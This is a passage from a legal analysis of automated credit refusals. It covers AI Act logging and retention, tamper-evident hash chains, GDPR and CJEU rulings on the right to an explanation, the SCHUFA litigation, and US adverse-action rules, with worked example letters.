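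| Threshold version | Pass mark 180, under lending policy 7 | Whether 140 was a failing score that day |
| Score and result | 10 + 15 + 75 + 40 = 140; refused | Whether a second run gives the original result |
| Reasons produced | High card use; short credit history; copy of the letter | Whether the reasons she received match the points she lost |
| Human actions | Clerk 17 opened the file at 11:05 and approved the refusal at 11:08 | Whether anyone had time to reconsider the case |

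The inputs are easy to record incorrectly. Many systems would store a link to the customer's file instead of copying the values. When the bureau sends a new balance in April, the link leads to the new balance, and the figure the model used in March is gone. The lender should keep the balance and the limit as well as the percentage calculated from them, because the mistake may lie in the division.

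A version number is useful only if someone still has that version. Article 18 requires documents to be kept for ten years, but it does not expressly list a working copy of the model. This hardly matters for a scorecard, because the documentation should contain the points table, but a lender using a model made of hundreds of decision trees needs the model file and the software to run it. The lender can ask the vendor to preserve old versions or deposit them with a third party.

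The lender has to record its reasons when it produces them. Reasons worked out eight months later with a newer method may be better, but they can't show what the applicant was told or whether it was true. The two times recorded for the clerk prove that the file was open for three minutes, but not that the clerk considered it carefully. A short note of what the clerk checked would be better evidence, though writing "reviewed, agree" 160 times a day adds very little.

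Several programs each produce part of this record. The bureau connection supplies the inputs, the vendor's model supplies the score, and the lender's own case software supplies the letter and the clerk's approval. Every program has to store the application number so that the parts can be matched. The programs' clocks should also agree, or the record may appear to show a clerk approving a refusal before the software made it.

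### Showing that nobody has changed the record

A complete record is less convincing if the lender could have edited it after the complaint arrived. One common protection is a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and a changed text almost always gives a different one. Each new code in the chain depends on the code before it:

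h(i) = H(h(i−1) + record i)

Here h(i) is the code for record number i, and the plus sign means joining the two texts end to end.

Real hash functions take too long to work out by hand, so in this example H is just the remainder after dividing by 97, written with two digits. The starting code is 00, and each record consists only of a score. The applicant scored 140, and the next two people scored 205 and 171. Some weeks later, an employee changes the applicant's score to 120 to make the refusal look more clear-cut.

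| Record | Original text | Original code | Text after the change | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00 + 140 | 43 | 00 + 120 | 23 |
| 2 | 43 + 205 | 40 | 23 + 205 | 22 |
| 3 | 40 + 171 | 13 | 22 + 171 | 55 |

If the employee changes only the score, the first check exposes it, because the stored code is 43 and the altered record gives 23. A more careful employee would recalculate all three codes. The new chain is then consistent from beginning to end, and the lender's own computers hold no sign of the change. To catch it, someone outside the lender's control must have a copy of the original last code, 13. The lender could send that day's last code to its auditor each evening. (The toy function is also easy to fool, since a score of 237 gives the same code as 140. Cryptographers design real hash functions so that finding such a substitute is impractical.)

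The outside copy shows only that the records haven't changed since the lender sent the code, not that they were true. If the bureau's balance was five weeks old, the chain preserves that old balance. If a manager refused someone by telephone and nobody recorded it, the chain has no gap to show that a record is missing. An employee can also alter the day's last records before the code goes to the auditor.

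Finding missing records requires a different check, such as comparing the log with a separately produced record. If the lender's mailing system sent 131 refusal letters and the log contains 128 refusals, three refusals are unaccounted for. Finding false records requires comparing the log with the original source, here the bureau's data or the applicant's card statement. Article 12 does not mention tamper evidence. The international draft includes checks that log data are accurate, complete and free from tampering, but does not specify a method.

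### How long the lender has to keep the record

Six months is short compared with the periods in American law. Federal credit rules require a lender to keep a consumer's application, the information it used to evaluate her and the notice of refusal for 25 months after notifying her. Colorado's new act requires three years.

| Rule | What the organisation keeps | Minimum period | Earliest end for a refusal on 6 March 2028 |
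|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Automatic logs under its control | Six months | 6 September 2028 |
| US federal credit rules | Application, information used, notice and reasons | 25 months | 6 April 2030 |
| Colorado | Records that show compliance | Three years | 6 March 2031, counting from the decision |

The American retention period is longer, but the required record is narrower in some respects. The official commentary to the credit rules allows a lender whose computer decides from the items typed into it to keep only those items instead of the whole application. This preserves the inputs but does not clearly preserve the version of the model, which is needed to run the decision again.

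Suppose the applicant complains on 6 November 2028, eight months after the refusal. She writes that she paid €3,600 off her card on 24 February, and encloses the statement. The vendor replaced scorecard 3.2 in June.

If the Irish lender deleted its logs after six months, it has a letter citing high card use but no record to check it against. The bureau's current data show a low balance, which proves little about her balance in March. The lender can invite her to apply again, but it cannot answer her complaint. It has still complied with Article 26(6), assuming that six months was appropriate to the system's purpose and that no financial or other law required a longer period.

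With the full record, finding the answer takes a few minutes. The balance of €4,600 was the bureau's figure for 31 January, 35 days before the decision. After her payment she owed €1,000, or 20% of her limit. If scorecard 3.2 gives 60 points for that level of card use, her total becomes 60 + 15 + 75 + 40 = 190, and she passes. The software worked as designed and the letter gave a genuine reason, but the lender refused her because of an old figure. The lender now knows what to correct, and might also check how many other applicants had made similar payments that February.

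A lender in Ohio would still have to hold the balance and the letter in month eight, and could probably reach the same conclusion if it had kept the scorecard. The European lender can reach it only if it keeps its records for longer than the minimum period. There is a good legal argument that it must, because Article 26(6) requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of at least six months, and people don't always discover within six months that a credit decision was wrong. Article 86 also sets no deadline for requesting an explanation.

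### The duty to delete

The GDPR, however, allows the lender to hold only the personal data it needs for its purposes, and only for as long as it needs them. With the scorecard, the record of the refusal contains four facts about the applicant and their sources, but with a machine-learned model that has 400 inputs, it would contain 400 facts. The lender would be holding this information about people who never became customers. Thieves could misuse it, and the lender's marketing department might be tempted to use it too.

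The AI Act doesn't settle the conflict. Its six-month minimum applies unless EU or national law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. During those six months the lender can normally rely on its legal duty to keep the logs, even if the applicant asks for their deletion. After that it needs another justification. The strongest is that the applicant may still challenge the decision, because the GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data needed to bring or defend legal claims. That exception supports keeping the record of a refusal until the time limit for a claim has passed, but not keeping everything indefinitely in case it proves useful.

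Explaining and correcting decisions are legitimate purposes for keeping records, in addition to the three in Article 12, and the lender should write them into its retention policy before relying on them. The applicant has a right to an explanation and a right to have wrong data corrected, and a lender that has destroyed the figures cannot properly honour either. One could read minimisation more strictly, as limiting the log to what the three purposes in Article 12 require, but that would protect the applicant's privacy while undermining these rights.

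Minimisation still rules out logging data that the model never received, or copying three months of bank statements when the scorecard used only four figures from them. The lender can also replace the applicant's name in the log with the application number, store the list linking the two separately, and restrict that list to complaints staff and auditors. However, removing all identifying details after six months would be a mistake, because the lender could no longer find the applicant's refusal, even though it could still study patterns across refusals.

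Under a workable schedule, the lender would keep the full record until the period for claims ends, then remove the identifying details and keep only what it needs to test for discrimination. A complaint or an investigation has to postpone that removal. US credit rules require a lender that knows it is under investigation to keep the relevant records until the matter is closed. In Europe, Article 18 of the GDPR (unrelated to Article 18 of the AI Act) lets an applicant require the lender to keep data it no longer needs if she needs them for a legal claim. She has to ask before the lender deletes them, though, and few people who have just been refused a loan will think to do so.

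Deletion also creates a problem for the hash chain, because once the lender erases record 1, nobody can recalculate its code from the original text. The usual solution is to hash each record together with a long random number and build the chain from the resulting fingerprints. The lender stores the record and the random number outside the chain. It can later delete both and keep the fingerprint, so the remaining codes can still be verified. The fingerprint may count as personal data for as long as the lender can connect it to the applicant, so the list of names and application numbers needs a deletion date too.

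## Explaining a decision under European law

When an applicant in Ireland asks a lender why it turned her down, her right to an answer under the GDPR depends on three articles with nearly the same wording. Article 13 applies when the lender collects data from her directly, for instance on the application form. Article 14 applies when the data come from someone else, such as a credit bureau, and Article 15 when she asks for access. If Article 22 covers the decision, each article entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

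Recital 71, in the regulation's non-binding preamble, lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment", but none of these articles mentions an explanation.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, then at Oxford, argued that the GDPR contained no right to have an individual decision explained. They relied partly on the drafting history. The European Parliament had wanted to include a right to an explanation in the binding text, but the final Article 22(3) lists only the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. Wachter and her colleagues concluded that the legislators had left out the right to an explanation on purpose.

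They also relied on timing. Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation to provide the information around the time it obtains the data, usually before it has decided anything, so it can describe only how the system works in general. They argued that Article 15 should mean the same thing because it repeats the same words.

The legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that year that information is "meaningful" only if it means something to the person receiving it, who is rarely a programmer. They argued that it should at least let her use her other rights, such as contesting a decision, which nobody can do effectively without knowing the reasons for it. They also doubted that general and individual explanations differ much, because someone with a complete description of a predictable system and a person's data can work out how it reached her result. This holds for our lender's scorecard,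 but only if the applicant gets the points table.

The timing argument is strong for Articles 13 and 14 but weaker for Article 15, because a person can request access after the decision. The argument from drafting history is harder to rebut. The dispute therefore depended on whether a court would give more weight to what the legislators had removed or to what was necessary to make the remaining rights effective.

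### A phone contract for €10 a month

The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) chose the second approach on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused to conclude or extend a contract with a customer, identified as CK, that would have cost her €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her not creditworthy enough.

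CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her, which was that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" when calculating her score. On 23 October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand the score, and that the company had broken Article 15 or at least failed to justify withholding the rest.

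This decision became final, but the company gave CK no further information. The Vienna city council, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused to do so because it considered that the company had met its duty. CK then sued in the Vienna Administrative Court.

That court noted that the information the company had given CK, including a score, showed very good credit standing, even though, according to the assessment behind the refusal, she could not afford €10 a month. The explanation therefore appeared to describe a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

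The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert listed four minimum items and a fifth that would let CK check them. The CJEU's reasoning is relevant to all five, though it did not address them one by one.

| Item on the expert's list | Position after the judgment |
|---|---|
| CK's personal data used for each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex | She is entitled to the data under the general right of access, and the explanation must let her understand which data the company used |
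| The mathematical formula behind the score | A complex formula alone is not an explanation, and the company does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm |
| The value she received for each factor | Not settled, though this is an obvious way of showing how the result arose |
| The ranges of data that receive the same value | Not settled; saying how far different data would have changed the result may be enough |
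| A list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers | If this contains other people's data, the company must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much she may see |

### The holding

The affected person may require the organisation to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach a specific result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. The CJEU described this as a "genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. It interpreted Article 15 in light of Recital 71 and the right to contest a decision, much as Selbst and Powles had proposed. The sceptics were right about the scope, however, because the holding covers only automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22.

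An organisation can fail this test by saying too much. The Court ruled out merely sending a complex mathematical formula, and also a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the organisation from explaining it. A lender with a model made of hundreds of decision trees therefore owes its applicants the same kind of explanation as one with four lines of points. (The four lines might even pass if sent as they are, since the objection was to complex formulas.)

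The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Many companies will like this kind of counterfactual explanation because it reveals little about the model. But the Court left it to the national judge whether to accept one, and still required that the person can understand which of her data the system used. Telling her "You would have been accepted with a higher income" may therefore not be enough if the system also used her address.

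The words "actually applied" may be the hardest to satisfy, because a simple and plausible reason fails the test if the model didn't use it. The Court said that CK could use her right of access to obtain the profile prepared for the phone operator, which conflicted with the score the company had shown her. The company also had to explain how it had produced that profile and why it differed from the score.

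However, the Court did not require an explanation detailed enough for the affected person to verify by herself. She can check the data about her, but to find out whether the stated reasons are the real ones, she will usually need a court or the authority, which can demand all the information it needs from the company.

### Trade secrets

EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known in the field, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect. A vendor's points table could easily qualify as one. Under the preamble to the GDPR, the right of access should not harm trade secrets, but protecting them should not lead an organisation to refuse all information.

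The CJEU requires an organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data to give the material to the competent authority or court. That body then weighs the interests in the particular case and decides whether the affected person may see all of the material or only part. Staff of data protection authorities have a duty of professional secrecy. An Austrian statute generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not permit such a rule, because a member state cannot fix the outcome of the weighing in advance.

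The judgment is less clear about when the organisation has to hand the material over, but it is probably once somebody disputes the letter they were sent. A literal reading would require a lender to contact the authority each time it left something out of a letter on grounds of secrecy. This would be absurd for a lender that refuses 131 people a day, and the authority is unlikely to want so many referrals. Either way, the applicant's claim is against our lender but the secret belongs to the vendor, so the lender needs the vendor's agreement to disclose the model's details to an authority, and should get this in the contract.

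German courts disagreed within weeks of the judgment. On 4 April 2025 LG München II (2025), a regional court in Munich, dismissed a claim because no information about the logic is due without an Article 22 decision, and because the company could in any case treat its algorithm as a trade secret. On 29 April LG Bayreuth (2025), another Bavarian regional court, ordered a credit agency to explain which data affected the score, how, and with what weight. It held that trade secrets did not prevent this, and that a person could be owed damages for feeling powerless because of a lack of transparency. The Bayreuth ruling is closer to the CJEU's on secrecy, since the Munich court seems to have accepted the secrecy claim without weighing the competing interests. The Munich court's point about Article 22 is stronger, because the CJEU's holding does depend on that article.

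### The SCHUFA case returns to Wiesbaden

The woman whose complaint led to the 2023 SCHUFA judgment still did not know how the agency had calculated her score. According to PPC Land, she had applied in July 2018 for a €5,000 loan from TeamBank, which sells loans as EasyCredit. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96% from a scorecard made specially for the bank. As an estimate of the chance that a borrower will pay, that score means about one in seven will not. The bank classed this as a "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan, although SCHUFA held no negative payment records on her.

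SCHUFA answered her questions with the types of data it generally used and a reference to its website. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse considered this sufficient. The administrative court in Wiesbaden disagreed on 19 November 2025, in a decision of 137 pages, and ordered the commissioner to take action against SCHUFA. (IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026), from a German chamber of commerce, dates the judgment 19 December, which is the date of the court's press release.)

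PPC Land reports that SCHUFA must:

- identify the categories of data it actually used, including any about her neighbourhood;
- explain why they help to predict whether someone will pay;
- rank them by their influence on her score;
- explain how changes in her data would have altered it;
- say why 85.96% counted as a high risk.

It may keep its formulas, exact coefficients and comparison groups secret. According to IHK Saarland's summary of the ruling, abstract or general information is not enough, and the explanation has to be individual.

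The ranking goes further than anything the CJEU expressly required. Ranking factors would be easy with our lender's scorecard but harder with a model whose factors interact, because different methods may rank them differently. The Wiesbaden court also found SCHUFA's argument for secrecy unconvincing because the agency had already announced a new score that people could calculate for themselves. A vendor that has not announced such a score would have a better argument. The court gave permission to appeal, including directly to Germany's Federal Administrative Court.

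In August 2025, Austria's Federal Administrative Court similarly required the credit agency KSV1870 to explain the scoring procedure it had actually applied.

### The Federal Court of Justice in October 2026

Germany's highest civil court took a narrower approach, or at least added a hurdle. In four parallel cases, people had demanded that SCHUFA give them more information about their scores. Schebitz (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Auskunft* that the agency had already given them their stored data and the scores it had passed on in the previous twelve months. Its tables showed each score, the rating level, the probability of payment, and the types of data used with the associated risk of default. The claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA calculated these figures.

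The Federal Court of Justice partly set aside the appeal judgments and sent the cases back to Dresden for a new hearing. Nicolas (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that the right to details of the calculation depends on whether a company relies decisively on the score when deciding about a contract. In the press, taz's *Urteil des Bundesgerichtshofs* (2026) presented the ruling as forcing SCHUFA to be more transparent, while Nicolas saw a victory for the "data collectors".

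Both are defensible. The ruling accepts that SCHUFA can owe a fuller explanation, but Schebitz notes that it also raises the requirements for claimants. A refused applicant knows that the bank asked for her score but rarely knows whether it mattered, because that depends on the bank's internal rules and on how often it lends to people with low scores. In the Wiesbaden case, TeamBank had confirmed that it requested the special score for every application, and the court considered this reliance sufficient even though the bank also looked at income and existing debts. Applicants without such a statement from their bank may struggle to prove that it relied on the score. The Dresden court will have to decide how much evidence they need.

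This obstacle matters less to our applicant because her lender runs the model itself. If the software refused her application without human involvement, she doesn't have to prove that a separate company relied on the score.

### SCHUFA's new score

The litigation concerns SCHUFA's old scores. Its new score has applied since March 2026 (Hartmann, 2026, *Schufa*) and ranges from 100 to 999 points (*Bis zu 999 Punkte*, 2026). The score is the sum of published point values for twelve criteria. The old system used about 100 criteria according to Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, and more than 250 according to PPC Land. The legal scholar Blasek (2025) gives the larger figure for six separate industry scores, which may account for the difference.

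If Germany's dominant credit agency can publish its criteria and points under the redesign and stay in business, other companies will find it harder to make the common argument that a short individual explanation would ruin them.

In September 2026 Hesse described an investigation by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which found that SCHUFA still ran other models alongside its public score, some of them more complex, including a separate score for mortgages. Rhein-Zeitung's *Berechnung zu Kreditwürdigkeit* (2026) reported that SCHUFA rejected the criticism that it was less transparent than it had promised. Companies can still obtain additional credit data on request. In a question that the government answered on 19 May (Bundestag, 2026), members of the German parliament had already complained that people would continue to depend on ratings they could hardly follow.

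Other models are not unlawful in themselves, and a mortgage lender may well need different information from a phone company. But they create a risk of repeating CK's experience. If a bank refuses a mortgage because of the mortgage score, an explanation of the twelve public criteria would be useless to the applicant, however clear and accurate, because it would describe a calculation that the bank didn't use.

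### Fines in Berlin and Hamburg

Two German authorities have fined financial companies for failing to explain automated refusals of credit cards. The Berlin authority (BlnBDI) fined a bank €300,000 before the CJEU had ruled in SCHUFA or Dun & Bradstreet. In its statement on the 2023 annual report, BlnBDI (2024) said that the bank had refused to give a customer comprehensible information about the reasons. "Those affected must be able to understand the automated decision," said the commissioner, Meike Kamp, in IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*. BlnBDI's statement doesn't name the bank, but GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Deutsche Kreditbank* does. It dates the fine 31 May 2023 and lists breaches of Article 15(1)(h), Article 22(3) and the general duty of transparency.

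The Hamburg fine was larger. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), a statement by the city's data protection authority, announced a penalty of €492,000 against an unnamed financial company. Its software had refused several customers despite their good credit standing. When they asked for reasons, the company did not adequately meet its duties to inform them. The authority reduced the fine considerably because the company, which accepted the penalty, then worked hard to improve its process and cooperated fully. According to the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen, the company had replied to the customers with boilerplate, but the authority's statement does not mention this.

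In both cases, the authority objected to what the company did after a customer asked for reasons. Neither statement faults the company for using software to decide. A lender's reply to an access request is therefore one of the riskier documents it sends, and the lender should not use a template written for the application form. Pressure from organised complainants is also growing. According to datenschutz notizen, the privacy group noyb coordinated access requests by 2,440 people to another credit agency, CRIF, and evaluated more than 40,000 records of queries about them. Requests on that scale can expose standard replies that no single applicant would recognise as standard.

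### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right has a large gap because it covers only solely automated decisions. If a clerk genuinely reconsiders each refusal, the CJEU's holding doesn't apply. Article 86 of the AI Act can still require an explanation, because it covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, whether or not a person reviews that output first.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
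|---|---|---|
| Who owes the explanation | The organisation responsible for the automated decision, which may be a credit agency | The deployer that takes the decision |
| Software covered | Any that processes personal data | High-risk AI systems in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure |
| Decisions covered | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Based on the system's output, with such effects, and harmful in the person's view to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
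| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 has two further exceptions. Its second paragraph allows EU law, or national law that complies with EU law, to restrict the right to an explanation. A government might do this to protect police investigations. Under the third paragraph, the right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it.

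*Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000 Fine* (2025), by the law firm Clyde & Co, argues that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR already grants the explanation, but that information about the system's role in the procedure goes beyond Article 15 and the CJEU's case law. On this view, an applicant refused by software alone might use the GDPR to learn which data counted against her, and Article 86 to learn whether the score was final or one step among several. The words "to the extent" in Article 86 support this reading. Article 86 would add little, though, since a lender can hardly explain the procedure it actually applied, under the GDPR, without mentioning what the software did.

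Article 86 of the AI Act adds most when a person has made the final decision, because the "main elements of the decision" should then include that person's reasons. If a clerk refused an applicant because her employment contract was about to end, a letter explaining only her score would be incomplete.

When a bank buys only a finished credit score, the credit agency operates the AI system and the bank decides on the loan. The bank could then argue that it isn't the deployer, and the agency could argue that it made no decision. The CJEU closed a similar gap in the GDPR by treating the score itself as a decision, but no court has yet done so under Article 86. Judges would have good reason to do the same, because otherwise a bank could avoid the duty to explain by outsourcing the model.

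Clyde & Co, writing before the delay to the high-risk rules, gave 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. The right applies only to high-risk systems, so applicants probably cannot rely on it until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. The right should be available for our refusal of 6 March 2028.

### Two letters to the refused applicant

The lender's first draft might look like this:

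> We are sorry that we cannot offer you a loan. We assess applications with a statistical system that uses a range of information, including your use of existing credit, the length of your credit history, late payments and recent applications. Our decision reflects your overall profile. We cannot provide further details because the calculation is a trade secret.

The letter's main defect is that the lender could send it to every refused applicant without changing a word, even though nothing in it is false. The applicant cannot tell which facts the lender held about her, which of them counted against her, or what would have changed the result, so she has nothing specific to contest. The claim of secrecy makes the letter worse, because the lender uses it to refuse all detail instead of looking for something it could disclose, and does not say that an authority or court would have to weigh the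 claim. Attaching the vendor's technical manual would not fix this, because the applicant would then have to work out from it why she was refused.

A better draft uses the record of her case:

> We refused your application of 6 March 2028 because it received 140 points and we required 180. Our software used four facts about you. According to the credit bureau's figures for 31 January 2028, you were using €4,600 of your €5,000 card limit, or 92% (10 of 70 points). Your first credit account was 14 months old (15 of 60 points). You had no late payments in the past two years (75 of 75 points) and had made one credit application in the past six months (40 of 45 points). You lost the most points for high card use, followed by your short credit history. In our past lending, people in either situation missed payments more often. You would have received 190 points with a card balance of €1,000, or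 185 points with your actual balance but a credit history of eight years. In either case, we would have approved the loan. The software calculated the score and refused the application, and an employee approved the refusal without reassessing your case. If any of these facts are wrong or out of date, please tell us. You can also give us your view, contest the decision and ask for a person to reconsider it.

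This letter arguably passes. It describes the calculation the lender applied to her, names the data and shows how different data would have changed the result, and it can be read in two minutes. It also ranks the factors and explains why they matter, as the Wiesbaden court required of SCHUFA. The sentence about the employee covers the software's role under Article 86, and it must be true. If the employee had properly reconsidered the application, the lender should have said so and given the employee's reasons.

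The vendor might object to disclosing the points, although the letter gives only the applicant's points and the maximum for each factor, not the points for every other level of card use. If the vendor insists on keeping even these figures secret, the lender could remove them and keep the four facts, their order of importance and the two examples of a different result. A court might accept that version too, although the applicant would find it harder to see how close she came. A model with 400 inputs is a bigger problem, because a letter listing them all would no longer be concise, and a letter listing four would need a sound method of choosing them.

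The date beside the card balance may be the most useful detail in the letter, though it is easy to leave out. The applicant could use it to see in March that the balance predated her 24 February payment, and send her card statement the same day instead of complaining in November.

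## Stating reasons under United States law

If the refused applicant lived in Ohio, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, would require the lender to write to her even if she asked for nothing. The letter could be far shorter than the Irish one. "Proportion of card limit in use" and "length of credit history" would probably be enough as reasons.

### The rule on refusal letters

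The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A refusal must be in writing and include the lender's name and address, a standard paragraph about discrimination, and the name of the federal agency that supervises the lender. It must also either state specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to request them. If she does, the lender has another 30 days to answer, so she could receive the reasons as late as 120 days after completing her application. The lender has the same duty when it closes an account or refuses to raise a credit limit.

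The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Under the regulation, a lender can't simply cite its "internal standards or policies" or say that the applicant failed to achieve a qualifying score. "You scored 140 and needed 180" is therefore not a lawful statement of reasons on its own, even if true, because it leaves out what lowered the applicant's score.

The official commentary does not set a number of reasons that lenders must give, although lenders often treat four as the limit. It says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, but it also forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason, so a lender with five principal reasons should give all five.

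Each reason must describe a factor that the lender actually considered or scored. If a scorecard gives points for the age of the applicant's car and this was a principal reason for the decision, the letter must say "age of automobile", even if she cannot see how her car relates to repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. The missing explanation hardly matters when the reason is credit card use, since most people will guess that theirs was too high. "Number of credit accounts" is less helpful, because she could have too many or too few.

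The CFPB commentary also covers decisions that software and a person make together. Suppose the software refuses anyone below 150 points, approves anyone at 180 or above, and sends the rest to a clerk. If the software refuses an applicant with 140 points, the reasons must come from the scorecard. If the clerk refuses an applicant with 165, the reasons must come from both the scorecard and the clerk's assessment. If the clerk refuses an applicant who passed with 190, the reasons must come only from the clerk's assessment, even if the scorecard used some of the same facts.

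### Choosing the principal reasons

A refused applicant has usually lost points on several factors, and the lender needs a way to decide which were the principal ones. The commentary describes two methods, both of which compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average. One uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

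A second applicant's lender uses a different scorecard with a pass mark of 140, and he scored 110. "Enquiries" are other lenders' recent requests for his credit report.

| Factor | His points | Average, near-pass applicants | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 35 | 15 | 50 | 30 |
| Card use | 15 | 40 | 25 | 42 | 27 |
| Enquiries | 30 | 32 | 2 | 36 | 6 |
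| Income | 45 | 35 | −10 | 37 | −8 |
| **Total** | **110** | **142** | **32** | **165** | **55** |

The applicant's shortfall on each factor is the average points minus his own. His largest shortfall is in card use when he is compared with people who barely passed, but in length of credit history when he is compared with all applicants. The order changes because people who barely passed also tend to have short histories, averaging 35 points against 50 for all applicants, so his shortfall in history is smaller against that group. Their card use is close to everyone else's.

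Both methods are lawful, and section 1002.9 does not require the lender to list the reasons in order of importance. A letter that gives both factors would be much the same under either method, but a letter that gives only one could mislead the applicant. He needs 30 more points to reach the passing score of 140. Raising his card-use points to the near-pass average would add 25, so he would still fail with 135. Matching the average history of all applicants would bring him to exactly 140, but he can do that only by waiting. With shortfalls this large, both factors look like principal reasons, so the lender should disclose both.

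Adding more reasons would make the letter worse. The applicant scored only two or six points below average on enquiries, depending on which average is used. A lender that always gave four reasons would also have to list income, on which he scored above both averages.

The lender may calculate the averages while developing the scorecard or while using it. If its applicants have changed since it calculated the averages, they may no longer represent current applicants. To reproduce the letter later, the lender needs both the averages and the points. It should choose one method in advance so that nobody can pick the more convenient answer after a complaint.

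Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar. The Irish letter ranked factors by how many points the applicant fell short of the maximum, a method that might not meet this test on every scorecard. If credit history carried 100 points that only people with thirty years of credit could earn, it would rank first for almost everybody. All these methods depend on points that add up, so they do not transfer easily to machine-learned models whose factors interact.

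### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act adds

A lender that relied even partly on a credit report has further duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). The main ones are in the U.S. Code's *Requirements on users of consumer reports*. The lender must identify the credit bureau and state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it. It must also tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete in it.

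If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of enquiries is one of them. Unlike the ECOA reasons, these factors must appear in order of importance.

These key factors do not satisfy the credit rule, because they explain the bureau's score and not the lender's refusal. Suppose an applicant's bureau score is 655, and the key factors are a late payment and high card use. The lender accepts scores above 640 but refuses her because her income is too low for the loan she wants. The key factors are accurate, but she might spend a year improving her payment record and be refused again for the same reason. The commentary therefore treats providing the key factors and stating the reasons for refusal as separate duties. Some phrases may appear in both lists, but the lender cannot simply copy the bureau's list into its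 own statement of reasons.

The FCRA applies to anyone who takes an adverse action based on a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers, while the ECOA applies only to creditors. A landlord who rejects a tenant because of a credit report must tell her where the report came from and how to dispute it, but has no duty under the ECOA to give her the principal reasons for the rejection.

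The FCRA also covers some information from sources other than credit bureaus. If a lender refuses an applicant personal credit based even partly on an outside company's data about her character or way of living, she has 60 days to ask in writing for the nature of that information. The lender must tell her of her right to ask when it refuses her.

### The withdrawn circulars on complex algorithms

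None of these rules mentions machine learning. The CFPB tried to make their application explicit in two circulars, which it has since withdrawn.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. The circular also warned that methods which explain a model after the fact only approximate it, and that the lender must be able to check the accuracy of the approximation.

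The second, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), dealt with the regulation's sample forms, which include a checklist of common reasons. If a model rejected an applicant because of her profession, the lender would probably break the law by ticking "insufficient projected income", even if it saw her profession as a guide to her future income. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped could not simply write "purchasing history", and would probably have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods she bought.

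The CFPB withdrew both circulars and 65 other guidance documents on 12 May 2025 in a Federal Register notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The bureau explained that it would now issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance. It also said that it was cutting its enforcement work and did not think anyone's reliance on the guidance justified keeping it. It objected that some guidance went beyond the law, but did not cite either circular as an example. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

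The circulars were never binding on lenders. Their argument consisted mostly of quotations from the statute, section 1002.9 and the official commentary, all of which remain in force. In August 2026, *Appendix C to Part 1002* of the Code of Federal Regulations still included the notes to the sample forms. Under those notes, a lender whose real reason is missing from the checklist does not comply by ticking the closest listed reason. Lenders therefore still have no exception for models that are too complicated to explain.

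The withdrawal leaves more room to dispute how specific a reason must be. Under the notes to the sample forms, a lender that considers references only from banks should write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" is too broad. That example supports a stricter reading, though a lender could argue that "purchasing history" is as specific as "length of residence", which the commentary expressly permits. The stricter reading is more convincing. "Length of residence" identifies a single fact about the applicant, while "purchasing history" could refer to almost anything she has bought.

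### What changed in Regulation B in 2026

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a final rule amending Regulation B, effective 21 July. The rule removed the "effects test", narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy organisation that opposes the rule, confirms in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that the section on refusal letters is unchanged.

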